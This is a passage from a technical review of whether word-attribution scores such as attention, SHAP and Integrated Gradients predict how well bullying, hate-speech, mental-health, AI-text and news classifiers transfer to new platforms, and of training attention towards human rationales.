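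Together, the two papers also give some evidence against using attention as a warning sign. HateBERT trained on Twitter had a lower correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients than BERT, but scored higher on both of the other platforms (0.68 against 0.53, and 0.67 against 0.62). Two classifiers are too few to show a trend. The same-platform scores are identical in both papers, even though the papers describe different dataset sizes and splits, so these scores should count as evidence only once.

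### Abuse detection since 2025

More recent work has improved the methods and made the task look harder, but it has done little to settle what BERT relied on in these experiments. Eilertsen and colleagues compared individual heads and layers before choosing which attention weights to train on HateXplain. Elsafoury and colleagues averaged 48 heads, which could have hidden a few heads that attend strongly to abusive words.

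*Moderating Harm* (2025) tested three large language models on cyberbullying in YouTube comments. All three had trouble with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. A part-of-speech analysis would count the noun and adverb in a sarcastic "well done, genius" as the right kind of word, but they ordinarily express praise. High scores on those words would not show whether the model had understood the insult. The paper recommends that moderation systems consider the rest of the conversation and combine models with different strengths.

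Context matters even more if bullying is a pattern of behaviour towards someone. Verma, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues argue in *BullyBench* that a choice between "bullying" and "not bullying" oversimplifies the relationships involved. They developed a new dataset with 15- and 16-year-olds, partly because existing datasets about young people rely on scripted role-play that lacks the realism of actual conversation. "See you tomorrow" may be friendly, or it may be a threat if it follows a week of harassment. A classifier that reads only those three words cannot distinguish the two, whichever words it attends to.

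## Whether a mismatch predicts failure on another platform

Elsafoury and colleagues suggested that a bullying classifier with high word scores on auxiliary verbs and punctuation might do badly on new kinds of text. A reliable warning of this kind would be useful because developers can score the words of posts they already have in an afternoon, while collecting and labelling posts from a new platform can take weeks.

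Getting from word scores to a forecast takes three premises:

1. The word scores show what the model relies on.
2. The features that people use to recognise bullying hold across platforms, and the model's other features do not.
3. A model that relies on features that do not hold across platforms loses accuracy elsewhere.

All three are plausible, but the exceptions are common enough to matter.

### From word scores to what the model relies on

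The case for predicting failure from a mismatch is strongest when the scores measure a word's influence on the output, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores do. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned four transformers on film reviews and on tweets labelled for hate speech. They compared SHAP with attention by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring the effect on the prediction. SHAP did better than attention for every model on both datasets.

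The comparison favours SHAP somewhat, because SHAP gets its scores by removing words and the test removes words too. The hate-speech classifiers are also odd models to explain, because even the most accurate of the four was right only 91.3% of the time. Always answering "not hate" would have been right 94.2% of the time, since only 5.8% of the tweets were hate speech.

A mismatch found in attention weights may not predict failure on another platform, because even on the original platform the model may not rely on a full stop that gets a large weight. A developer who wants an early warning should therefore start with SHAP or Integrated Gradients and confirm the result by changing words in the input.

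Even faithful scores describe only the scored texts. Suppose a classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments that never contain the word "noob", a common insult among gamers. Scores from those comments won't cover the word, so they can't show whether the classifier will respond to it correctly on a gaming forum.

### Which features hold across platforms

An insult aimed at a person is relevant to bullying by definition, so it should matter on every site. A full stop after a space correlates with bullying only through some accident of data collection, which probably won't recur in the next dataset. This is a good argument about features such as "an insult aimed at a person".

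Word scores, however, are tied to specific words, and the insults people use vary a great deal between sites. A classifier that has memorised one forum's insults may therefore match the annotators' marks almost perfectly but miss most of the bullying on another forum. Function words vary much less. "You are" addresses the reader on both Twitter and Wikipedia, so a classifier that has learned to connect "you are" with a hostile word after it has learned a pattern that applies on both sites.

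Another reason the annotators' marks can be specific to the dataset is that the HateXplain posts came from a search for abusive terms. A model that matches the marks may have learned little more than the terms on the search list.

Some features that nobody would mark are probably stable as well. If angry people type in capitals everywhere, capitals will help a classifier everywhere.

### What a shortcut costs

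Let $q$ be the share of posts on which a shortcut points to the right label. A classifier that follows only this shortcut has accuracy $q$ on any platform, so moving it to a new platform costs

$$q_{\text{home}}-q_{\text{new}}.$$

The loss depends on how much $q$ changes between platforms. Even a sensible feature causes a large loss if its $q$ falls, and a silly one causes none if its $q$ stays the same.

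Most classifiers also use several features at once, so if one fails on a new platform, the others may be enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained a film-review classifier on reviews with planted "!" and "?" marks. It performed fairly well on reviews with ordinary punctuation and failed completely only when they swapped the marks. Both tests used the same classifier, so any word scores computed on its original reviews would have been the same, and nobody could have predicted both results from them.

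A classifier that uses no shortcut can also do worse on a new platform if bullying is rarer there. Suppose it catches 80% of bullying posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others on every platform. If 36.5% of posts are bullying, as in the user comments that Verma and colleagues collected, its F1 for bullying is 0.85. If 5.6% are, as on their question-and-answer sites, its F1 is 0.61, because just over half of the posts it flags are harmless. Its AUC would not change, because AUC is the chance that a random bullying post scores higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on how common bullying is.

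Different label definitions can also make a classifier fail on another platform. If annotators on one site count any insult as bullying and those on another count only repeated abuse, a classifier that perfectly imitates the first group will mislabel every isolated insult on the second site. Text length matters too, since a short post gives the classifier less information.

Two platforms usually differ in all these respects at once, so finding both a mismatch and a large loss doesn't show that one explains the other.

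### Mental-health classifiers on Reddit and Twitter

Pall and Yadav measured the loss and the word scores for the same models. They fine-tuned four transformers on 35,556 posts from a Kaggle collection labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested them on 7,620 other posts from that collection, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets.

To get word scores, they took 200 texts from each platform and computed gradient saliency, using the length of each token's gradient. They combined the scores for each word and listed the top ten words for each model, label and platform. If two lists share $k$ words, their overlap is

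$$J=\frac{k}{20-k},$$

so one shared word gives 0.053 and three give 0.176. This table adds up the shared words over the four labels, out of a possible 40.

| Model | Home AUC | Reddit AUC | Loss | Words shared with Reddit | Twitter AUC | Loss | Words shared with Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 34.5% | 1 | 0.596 | 39.5% | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 35.4% | 4 | 0.603 | 38.9% | 2 |
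| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 30.3% | 3 | 0.611 | 37.9% | 2 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.985 | 0.703 | 28.6% | 2 | 0.605 | 38.6% | 0 |

The last model had already trained on the collection that the Reddit comments came from, so its Reddit result isn't a fair test of transfer. The percentages understate the loss in performance because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. BERT lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing when tested on Reddit and about 80% on Twitter.

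The Kaggle and Twitter lists had no words in common for 14 of the 16 combinations of model and label. Several facts weigh against concluding from this that the models failed because they relied on words that were useful only on the platform they were trained on.

Word overlap does not predict how the models rank on Reddit. RoBERTa had the highest mean overlap between Kaggle and Reddit, about 0.057, but also the largest loss on Reddit. For anxiety, RoBERTa's two lists shared three words and the other models' lists shared none, yet RoBERTa's AUC on Reddit was slightly lower than the others' (0.686, against 0.693 to 0.705). These results provide no evidence of a relationship, though four models are far too few to rule one out.

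A difference in vocabulary alone can lower the overlap. Suppose a classifier correctly treats any expression of despair as a sign of depression. If people on one site write "hopeless" and "worthless" while people on another write "done" and "numb", the lists will differ completely even though the classifier works on both. The Reddit comments averaged 13.5 words, so 200 of them contain only about 2,700 words, and the list can include only words that occur in them. The Reddit and Twitter lists had at least one word in common for 14 of the 16 combinations, although the classifiers did badly on both platforms. Both sets consist of short messages labelled for emotion, so the overlap may mostly reflect how similar the texts are.

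A useful comparison would be the overlap between two separate samples of 200 Kaggle posts. If the word lists from those samples also had few words in common, the figures for Reddit and Twitter would mean very little. Pall and Yadav instead compare the overlap with 0.0001, the value for words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, which is very easy to exceed. They also warn that gradient saliency can vary between training runs and may not be faithful, and they advise against treating the low overlap as definitive.

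They also did not measure attention or compare the scores with words that people had marked. The closest comparison was with a list of 45 terms from psychiatric definitions and clinical word lists. For Kaggle, where the models did extremely well, only 0 to 30% of the top ten words were on this list. For Reddit and Twitter, none were. All four models then failed on the other platforms. Because every model had the mismatch and every model failed, these results can't show whether a better match would have helped.

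### Labels, proportions and length in the same study

The labels are another possible explanation. Nobody had labelled the Reddit comments or the tweets for mental health. Pall and Yadav instead used existing emotion labels, counting sadness and disappointment as depression, fear as anxiety, and anger and annoyance as stress. A comment that expresses disappointment with a film therefore counts as depression, and a classifier trained on posts about depression would be marked wrong for correctly classifying it as something else.

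They checked their choice by merging labels in different ways, for example into just "normal" and "not normal", and the losses hardly changed. But disappointment is not a symptom however the labels are merged, so this check doesn't show whether the emotion labels measure the right thing. Two of the four schemes also gave identical losses for every model on both platforms, which suggests that they were the same scheme in practice.

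The label proportions also differed, with depression making up 56.6% of the Kaggle posts, 30.1% of the tweets and 6.6% of the Reddit comments. F1 averaged over the labels was between 0.862 and 0.883 on the training platform and between 0.303 and 0.332 on Reddit. The different proportions could explain part of that fall, but they do not explain the fall in AUC well.

Post length may better explain the failures on other platforms. Kaggle posts averaged 118 words, but the models read only the first 64 tokens, so 59% of the posts were cut off. Almost none of the tweets or Reddit comments were long enough to be cut off. Based on the published ratios, BERT seems to have classified about 90% of the Reddit comments as normal, compared with under 30% of the Kaggle posts. It identified at most 17% of the Reddit comments labelled as depression. If most of the short Kaggle posts were normal, BERT may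 have learned to classify short posts as normal, which a list of top words would not reveal.

The Kaggle collection also combines posts from several social media platforms, so the test does not strictly compare one platform with another. If most of the normal posts came from one site and most of the others from elsewhere, a classifier could get a very high home AUC by recognising the site.

One of two attempted repairs was temperature scaling, which makes a model less confident by dividing all its scores by a single number before softmax. On average, this cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.364 to 0.044. But it left AUC almost unchanged, so overconfidence was a separate problem from poor ranking.

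The other repair was three more rounds of training on a tenth of the new platform's texts, 625 comments or 286 tweets. It raised AUC by 0.216 on average, and BERT went from 0.642 to 0.819 on Reddit. The average gain is 0.197 without one suspiciously large gain on Twitter, and all the results come from a single random seed. The gains show that the models could quickly learn useful information from the new texts, but not what the models had been missing, because a few hundred examples can teach a model new vocabulary or a new way of labeling, such as counting anger as stress. Pall and Yadav acknowledge that fully separating a mismatch in labels from a failure to transfer would require clinical labels for the Reddit and Twitter texts.

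### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem. They often score close to 100% on text like their training data but do badly on other text, and three papers from 2026 investigate why.

*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supporting the whole argument. The researchers fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to detect AI text on Wikipedia. They trained one version on articles written in response to a generic request for an article on a topic, and another on the output of specific editing tasks, such as summarising an article for its opening section. The English version trained on editing tasks averaged 89.7% accuracy across editing tasks, generic Wikipedia articles, news and reviews. No version trained on generic English text scored above 73.3% on the editing tasks, although every version scored at least 92.8%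 on its own kind of text.

The word scores fit this pattern well. According to SHAP, the detector trained on generic Wikipedia articles depended heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#", which Wikipedia and other software use for headings. The detector trained on editing tasks gave more weight to meaningful words. Someone who saw these scores beforehand could have correctly predicted which detector would do better on another platform.

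But the editing tasks were also harder because their output was closer to human writing. A detector trained on easier cases might fail on them even if its training data had no formatting marks. Removing the marks and retraining would show how much of the drop in accuracy they caused. Attention to meaningful words did not guarantee that a detector would work on other tasks either. When Quaremba and colleagues trained detectors on one editing task and tested them on the others, average accuracy in English ranged from close to chance to 72.1%.

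In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for causes of poor generalization in the texts. They trained a detector for every combination of seven AI models, six ways of prompting and four kinds of text (abstracts, news, reviews and answers to questions), using two pretrained transformers. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test texts matched the training conditions, but as low as 57% when detectors trained on abstracts were tested on news.

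They then measured 80 linguistic features, such as the share of past-tense verbs, and computed how far the gap between human and AI text changed from training to test:

$$\Delta_f=\big(f^{\text{train}}_{\text{human}}-f^{\text{train}}_{\text{AI}}\big)-\big(f^{\text{test}}_{\text{human}}-f^{\text{test}}_{\text{AI}}\big).$$

If $\Delta_f$ correlates with accuracy, the feature may help to explain transfer. When only the AI model changed, the largest correlations were 0.416 for past-tense verbs with one transformer and 0.385 for the pronoun "it" with the other. When the kind of text changed, the closest case to a new platform, the largest were about 0.3, both for passive verbs. With 80 features, some will correlate by chance. After correcting for this, Xia and colleagues found 15 and 28 significant features for changes of AI model, but none for changes in the kind of text. There were fewer comparisons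 across kinds of text, so they could have missed a modest relationship.

These correlations are also hard to interpret because $\Delta_f$ can be positive or negative. Suppose human and AI text differ by five passive verbs per thousand words in abstracts and by one in news. Training on abstracts and testing on news gives a shift of 4, and the reverse gives −4. If accuracy falls from 100% to 60% in both directions, the correlation between shift and accuracy is zero, even though both drops came with shifts of the same size. As defined, the correlations mainly measure whether transfer is worse in one direction than in the other.

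The features also describe the data rather than the detectors. A detector might ignore passive verbs and fail because of another difference between abstracts and news. The study is therefore evidence about which kinds of text detectors have trouble transferring between, but it doesn't test whether word scores would have predicted the failures.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, did look at which features their detectors used. The detectors were older kinds of classifier, not transformers, and used up to 38 measurements of each text, such as sentence length and number of paragraphs. One of them, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had an F1 of 96.9 out of 100 on the PAN CLEF dataset it was trained on, but 67.2 on another dataset, COLING. According to SHAP, the PAN detector relied most on the variety of parts of speech, and the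 COLING detector on paragraph count and compressibility. They conclude that detectors learn the peculiarities of a dataset rather than signs of machine authorship.

Paragraph count is a convincing example of a shortcut. Among the COLING test texts that the detector classified correctly, the AI texts had a median of one paragraph and the human texts had a median of 17. A person could easily change the paragraph count of an AI answer by splitting it into several paragraphs when pasting it.

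The rest of the evidence is less reliable than it looks, because the software apparently computed the PAN detector's most important feature differently for the two datasets. The feature averages about 2.3 for human texts in PAN and 12 in COLING. The paper defines it as the entropy of the parts of speech, and an entropy of 12 bits would need more than 4,000 different parts of speech. If the computation did differ, a decision tree that splits texts at about 2.25 would put every COLING text on the same side and fail regardless of what it had learned about AI writing.

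AI models wrote about 64% of the PAN test texts, so a program that always answered "AI" would have an F1 of 78.4. The four classifiers trained on COLING scored 78.1 to 82.8 there. Pudasaini and colleagues describe this as better transfer, but scores so close to that baseline may show hardly any transfer. Even on COLING data, the best COLING detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts as AI.

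### A news classifier that transferred well

If a mismatch predicts failure, sensible word scores should accompany good transfer. Sobhy (2026) reports a case in *FrenchNews-7* where the two occurred together. The classifier, a fine-tuned CamemBERT (a French relative of BERT), sorts news articles into seven sections such as sport, politics and economy. Its F1 was 0.847 on articles from the 13 outlets in its training data and 0.799 on 2,100 articles from four outlets outside that data.

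Sobhy applied Integrated Gradients to 199 of the home articles. The ten highest-scoring words for each section related to its topic, and none identified a particular outlet. A careful developer would hope to see this before using the classifier on a new newspaper.

The good transfer has other possible explanations, though. All the texts were French news articles, and Sobhy labelled the new outlets' articles from the sections named in their web addresses, using the same 74 rules that had supplied most of the training labels. The differences in length, genre and labelling that make the mental-health results hard to interpret were therefore small or absent. A classifier with worse word scores might have transferred just as well, but Sobhy had no such classifier for comparison.

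Retraining on more balanced data gave better evidence that the classifier had not learned one newspaper's style. *Le Monde* supplied 37.8% of the articles. When Sobhy cut its share to match the next largest outlet and retrained the classifier, F1 on the new outlets was 0.802, practically the same as before.

The word scores also predicted little about the results for individual sections. The top words were related to the topic for all seven sections, but the classifier found 87% of the politics articles at the new outlets and only 52% of the economy articles. It often put economy articles under society or politics. A person who read 40 of these economy articles without seeing their addresses chose the economy section for only 22. Newspapers seem to disagree about what belongs in the economy section, and a classifier can't resolve that disagreement by attending to better words.

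One success can show that sensible scores and good transfer are compatible. To show that the scores predict transfer, one would also need to test classifiers with poor scores on the same outlets.

### A test that would settle the claim

There is good reason to check more than accuracy on the home platform. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same training data each time and changed only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was always between 83.6% and 84.8%.

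They then tested the copies on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. On such cases, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2% across the copies. Accuracy on the home dataset did not predict which copies would fail. The experiment does not show whether word scores would have predicted this.

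It also suggests a way to find out, which is to train many classifiers on one set of bullying posts and test them all on the same new platforms. The test posts, labels, proportions and text lengths are then the same for every classifier, so none of these can by itself explain why one does worse than another. Comparing results across different pairs of platforms doesn't hold these factors constant.

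Changing only the seed may not produce enough variety on ordinary text. Sobhy trained the news classifier with five seeds, and F1 on the new outlets ranged from 0.786 to 0.816. F1 varied less on the original outlets, but McCoy and colleagues found much more variation on sentences designed to cause errors. Researchers would probably also need to vary the pretrained model, the choice of training posts and the treatment of punctuation.

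Annotators first mark the reasons for the label in a set of posts from the home platform. The researchers then fix the scoring method, including which heads and layers to use for attention, and measure how well each classifier matches the marks, separately for attention and Integrated Gradients. They should publish the results before anyone runs the classifiers on the new platforms. Otherwise they could too easily try several scoring methods and report the one that happened to fit.

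The new posts need labels from people who follow the same instructions as the home annotators. For each classifier $m$, the researchers can then fit

$$\text{away}_m=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{home}_m+\beta_2\,\text{match}_m+\varepsilon_m,$$

where "home" and "away" are AUCs and "match" is the agreement with the marks. The claim predicts that $\beta_2$ is positive, so that of two classifiers with equal home scores, the one with the better match does better elsewhere. Using the raw loss instead would be misleading, since a classifier that was lucky on its home test would seem to lose more.

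Four models are too few to show whether a mismatch predicts failure on another platform. Even if the match were unrelated to how well models transfer, it would rank four of them correctly by chance one time in 24. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level would require about 29 independent classifiers, and a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85. Classifiers that share a pretrained model are not fully independent, so a study using them would need more. Verma and colleagues compared only two models, BERT and HateBERT, and the one with the lower correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients transferred better.

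Training attention towards the marked words and checking whether transfer improves does not directly test whether a mismatch predicts failure. The training also changes the classifier in other ways, and Herrewijnen and colleagues often got similar improvements by training attention towards random words.

If the match with Integrated Gradients predicted transfer and the match with attention did not, the problem would be using attention to show what a model relies on. If neither predicted transfer, either the features people use don't transfer better than other features, or relying on other features seldom hurts performance much. A positive result would still have to hold for several new platforms, because a feature that fails on one may work on another.

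To be useful, the forecast would also have to save work compared with labeling posts from the new platform. If accuracy is around 80%, a developer can estimate it to within about 8 percentage points by labeling 100 random posts. But when only 5.6% of posts are bullying, those 100 posts will include about six cases, too few to tell how much bullying the classifier misses. Finding 100 cases would mean labeling nearly 1,800 posts, so a tested warning based on word scores could save the most work there.

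## What happens when attention is trained to follow human rationales

To test whether human-like attention improves transfer, researchers train several copies of a model on the same labelled texts and, in some copies, penalise attention that departs from the words annotators marked. They keep the rest of the training the same. Comparing existing classifiers can't answer the question, because classifiers with different attention usually differ in other ways too. If human-like attention causes better transfer, the penalised copies should do better on outside data than copies trained without a penalty, and copies trained with a penalty that favours random words should show no improvement.

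The same experiment can show whether attention controls what the classifier uses. If it does, moving attention to the marked words should also make the predictions depend more on those words.

### A penalty on attention

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L=L_c+\lambda L_r.$$

$L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. $L_r$ measures how far attention is from a target, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts.

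Annotators mark each token 0 or 1, but attention weights must sum to 1, so researchers have to convert the marks into target weights. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) divides each mark by the number of marked tokens. Herrewijnen and colleagues applied softmax to the marks, which leaves some weight on every unmarked token.

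| | [CLS] | you | idiot | . | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Marks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks divided by their total | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax of the marks | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With the divided marks as the target, the squared differences add up to 0.535. If the classifier gives "bullying" a probability of 0.88, $L_c$ is $-\ln 0.88=0.13$, so the total loss is 0.66 when $\lambda=1$. Most of this loss comes from the attention term, although the classifier already predicts the right label. With the softmax target, the squared differences add up to only 0.20.

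The choice matters even more for long texts. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues used average 489 tokens, of which annotators marked 33. For a review of that length, softmax gives the marked tokens 16% of the total weight and the unmarked tokens 84%. Training towards this target is therefore a fairly mild way to make attention human-like.

Herrewijnen and colleagues compared five penalties. Three measure the distance from the target by squared error, absolute error or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The fourth adds up the attention on unmarked tokens, and the fifth applies when an unmarked token outranks a marked one. Because the penalties differ greatly in scale, they rescaled each one to start equal to the classification loss. The mean squared error of an untrained BERT on film reviews, for example, was only about $8\times10^{-7}$. They then searched for the best $\lambda$ between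 0.1 and 100.

### Human rationales against random words

The study fine-tuned BERT-base and DeBERTa, a later transformer, on four datasets with human rationales. It applied the penalty to the last layer's attention weights from the [CLS] token, averaged over heads.

| Task | Home dataset | Training texts | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | 1,472 | DynaSent, Yelp, SFU reviews |
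| Sentiment | SST film-review snippets | 6,541 | DynaSent, Yelp, SFU reviews |
| Hate speech | HateXplain | 14,102 | Dynahate, Ethos, White Supremacist Forum |
| Stance on a topic | VAST comments | 519 | SemEval-2016, PStance |

The control used random tokens, as many in each text as annotators had marked. The next table gives F1 scores for BERT trained on IMDb with the squared-error penalty. The scores are averaged over the outside test sets, with DynaSent's two rounds counted separately.

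| Training reviews | No penalty | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 1,472 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Human rationales did much better than random words with 100 reviews, but random words did better with 200 and nearly as well with 500. With the full dataset, the penalty made almost no difference. The large gain at 500 reviews probably came from preventing failed training runs. Without a penalty, F1 on IMDb itself averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.16 over three seeds, so at least one run must have learned much less than the others.

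HateXplain is the dataset most relevant to cyberbullying, and its detailed results are a little more favourable than the paper's summary, which excludes HateXplain from the improvements on outside datasets. BERT hardly learned the task from 100 or 200 posts. When it trained on the full dataset, using human rationales beat using no penalty in 13 of 15 comparisons (five penalties on three outside datasets) and beat using random words in 11. In those 11, the advantage over random words was only 0.01 to 0.03, and three seeds are too few to be sure of a difference that small.

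The DeBERTa results are weaker evidence than they seem. For models trained on SST, the out-of-domain scores are identical to two decimals in almost every case whether attention was trained to match human rationales or random targets, although the same models' in-domain scores differ. One set of out-of-domain scores was probably copied over the other by mistake.

Training with the Kullback–Leibler penalty made BERT's attention follow the human rationales more closely. On the full SST dataset, the AUC between attention and the rationales rose from 0.49 to 0.83, while the AUC for SHAP scores went from 0.64 to 0.61. By the SHAP measure, BERT's predictions depended no more on the words marked in the rationales than before.

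### Noise, memorisation and even attention

To test whether the penalty works as noise that hinders memorisation, Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the labels so that models could fit them only by memorising. Without a penalty, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Models with a penalty did not fit the shuffled labels, and their loss curves looked similar for human and random targets.

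This is good evidence that the penalty hinders memorisation, but noise may not be the reason. Both losses adjust the same parameters, so a strong penalty could slow memorisation by competing with the classification loss. The test also doesn't show that slower memorisation caused the gains on outside data.

A penalty that favours no particular words offers another comparison. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, rewarded attention for having high entropy,

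$$H=-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i,$$

which is greatest when every token gets the same weight. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, this improved task performance and reduced bias. Human-like attention can't explain those gains, because the method uses no rationales.

Herrewijnen and colleagues found that their version of the entropy penalty did about as well as no penalty, but they may not have tested the effect of spreading attention evenly. They multiplied each penalty by the classification loss divided by the penalty's starting value. The factors they report for the entropy penalty are mostly negative, and a negative factor reverses the penalty. If the code follows this description, training would have concentrated attention instead of spreading it.

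### A larger dataset where random targets hurt

Stacey and colleagues had already tried a baseline similar to the random targets that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe as unexplored, and got a different result. They trained BERT on 550,152 sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence describes a dog swimming and the second says that it is sleeping in its bed, "dog", "swims" and "sleeping" explain the contradiction. Stacey and colleagues took such words from annotators' explanations as the target and applied the penalty to three heads in the last layer. For the control, they shuffled the target within each sentence.

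| Test set | No penalty | Human explanations | Shuffled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the home dataset | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| MNLI, two outside sets | 72.3–72.5% | 73.2–73.4% | 71.2–71.5% |

These are accuracies, and the first two columns are averages over 25 seeds. The gains from human explanations are small but statistically significant. Accuracy also rose from 56.8% to 58.4% on HANS, a set of sentences designed to detect models that rely on shared words, though this gain isn't significant after correcting for the seven test sets. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult set, accuracy fell slightly.

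The amount of training data may explain why the controls give different results. A model trained on half a million examples is less likely to memorise them, so a penalty that mainly hinders memorisation helps little, and a random target interferes with learning. The task may also matter, because judging the sentence pairs often requires comparing a few specific words.

It is less clear that the training weakened a shortcut. SNLI-hard contains the pairs that a model misjudges when it sees only the second sentence. Training with human explanations removed about 4% of BERT's errors both there and on SNLI as a whole, so it gave no special benefit where the shortcut fails. Stacey and colleagues point out that accuracy rose about twice as much on SNLI-hard, but BERT's error rate there was already twice as high.

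### Training against a planted shortcut

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested shortcuts more directly with their film reviews that had "!" planted in positive reviews and "?" in negative ones. They varied how many of the 500 training reviews contained these marks. The table shows BERT's F1 with the squared-error penalty.

| Penalty target | 25% planted, marks reversed | 25% planted, unmodified text | 75% planted, marks reversed | 75% planted, unmodified text |
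|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Human rationales | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Random words | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Human rationales clearly did better than random words here. The random targets never included the planted marks, so both penalties discouraged attention to those marks. The extra benefit of human rationales must come from the other words they included.

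The improvement was limited, however. A classifier that ignored the marks would do about as well on reversed marks as on unmodified text, so an F1 of 0.27 still reflects heavy reliance on the marks. With 75% planted, human rationales raised F1 on unmodified text from 0.55 to 0.83 because the classifier had learned more from the words of the reviews. But it still followed the marks whenever they were present, and got nearly every review wrong when they were reversed.

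A larger $\lambda$ reduced BERT's reliance on the marks further. DeBERTa depended on them less from the start. With the absolute-error penalty and at the 75% planting rate, its F1 on reversed marks rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human rationales and to 0.20 with random words. These F1 scores are averages of only three runs. The published standard deviations for human rationales are the same at all three planting rates, so they are probably wrong and can't show how much the runs varied.

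SHAP scores barely reflected the change in BERT. With 75% planted, training attention to follow human rationales raised the AUC between attention and the rationales from 0.49 to 0.69, while the AUC for SHAP scores rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. BERT's predictions on unmodified text had changed a great deal, so a flat SHAP result on the other datasets doesn't prove that nothing changed there.

### Checking other word scores

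Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for a change using more kinds of scores. They trained a RoBERTa-type model on SST with 15 seeds per method and tested it on four sets of reviews from outside SST. One score, DecompX, traces each word's contribution through every layer to the output.

They trained some models on the usual sum of losses. For others, they minimised the classification loss while holding the penalty close to the lowest value the model could reach:

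$$\min L_c\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_r\le b.$$

The table shows each score's AUC against the SST rationales, followed by F1.

| Training | Attention | Gradient × input | DecompX | Home F1 | Mean outside F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.356 | 0.507 | 0.585 | 0.944 | 0.901 |
| Attention, sum of losses | 0.786 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| Attention, held to bound | 0.876 | 0.515 | 0.576 | 0.945 | 0.898 |
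| Rollout, held to bound | 0.632 | 0.676 | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.881 |

Training last-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with the rationales but barely changed the gradient and DecompX scores. ALTI, another score that follows the whole network, rose only from 0.590 to 0.645. Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer and found that the training had made only the top layer more human-like.

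A transformer can satisfy the penalty while still relying on other tokens because its layers mix information between positions. Suppose a classifier that detects bullying relies on the full stop in "you idiot .". An earlier layer can copy information about the full stop to the position of "idiot". The last layer can then satisfy the penalty by attending to "idiot", while the classifier still uses the information from the full stop.

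This trick is harder when the penalty applies to rollout, which covers every layer. Holding rollout to the bound moved every score towards the rationales, which is good evidence that the model relied on them more. It also made the model perform worse on all four outside datasets.

Ferreira and colleagues infer that relying more on human-marked words is not what improves transfer. The inference is reasonable, although F1 fell more on home data (by 0.033) than on outside data (by 0.020). The marked words seem to leave out evidence that helps on both. Also, an algorithm derived the SST rationales from phrase-level sentiment labels, so they may be worse guides than words that people marked as reasons.

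The small gain on outside data from ordinary attention training came partly from avoiding bad runs. On one set of film reviews, the standard deviation of F1 across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Ferreira and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how well the scores matched the rationales and how well the model did on outside data. They could have missed a moderate relationship with fifteen runs of one method, but the result doesn't support using the match to predict performance on outside data.

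### Supervised attention for hate speech

Eilertsen and colleagues trained a single BERT head, the one in layer 8 whose untrained attention had matched the HateXplain rationales poorly. They applied a squared-error penalty, with $\lambda=10$, only to offensive and hateful posts. Their target was the raw marks, which attention can't match when more than one word is marked, because attention weights sum to 1. The penalty is smallest when attention is divided equally between the marked words, so the ideal attention is the same as with marks divided by their total.

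Training brought the head's attention much closer to the human rationales. Its token F1 rose to 0.651, and its IOU F1, which counts matching spans, reached 0.539, compared with the 0.130 that Mathew and colleagues had measured for ordinary BERT attention. Classification performance changed little, with a macro F1 of 0.682 against 0.674 for ordinary BERT, and accuracy of 0.696 against 0.690.

Eilertsen and colleagues found that training any head in layers 6 to 11 gave similar results. They regard this as robustness, and it is if the goal is readable highlights. But if many different heads can learn to attend to the marked words while classification stays about the same, that attention probably has little to do with how the classifier produces its label.

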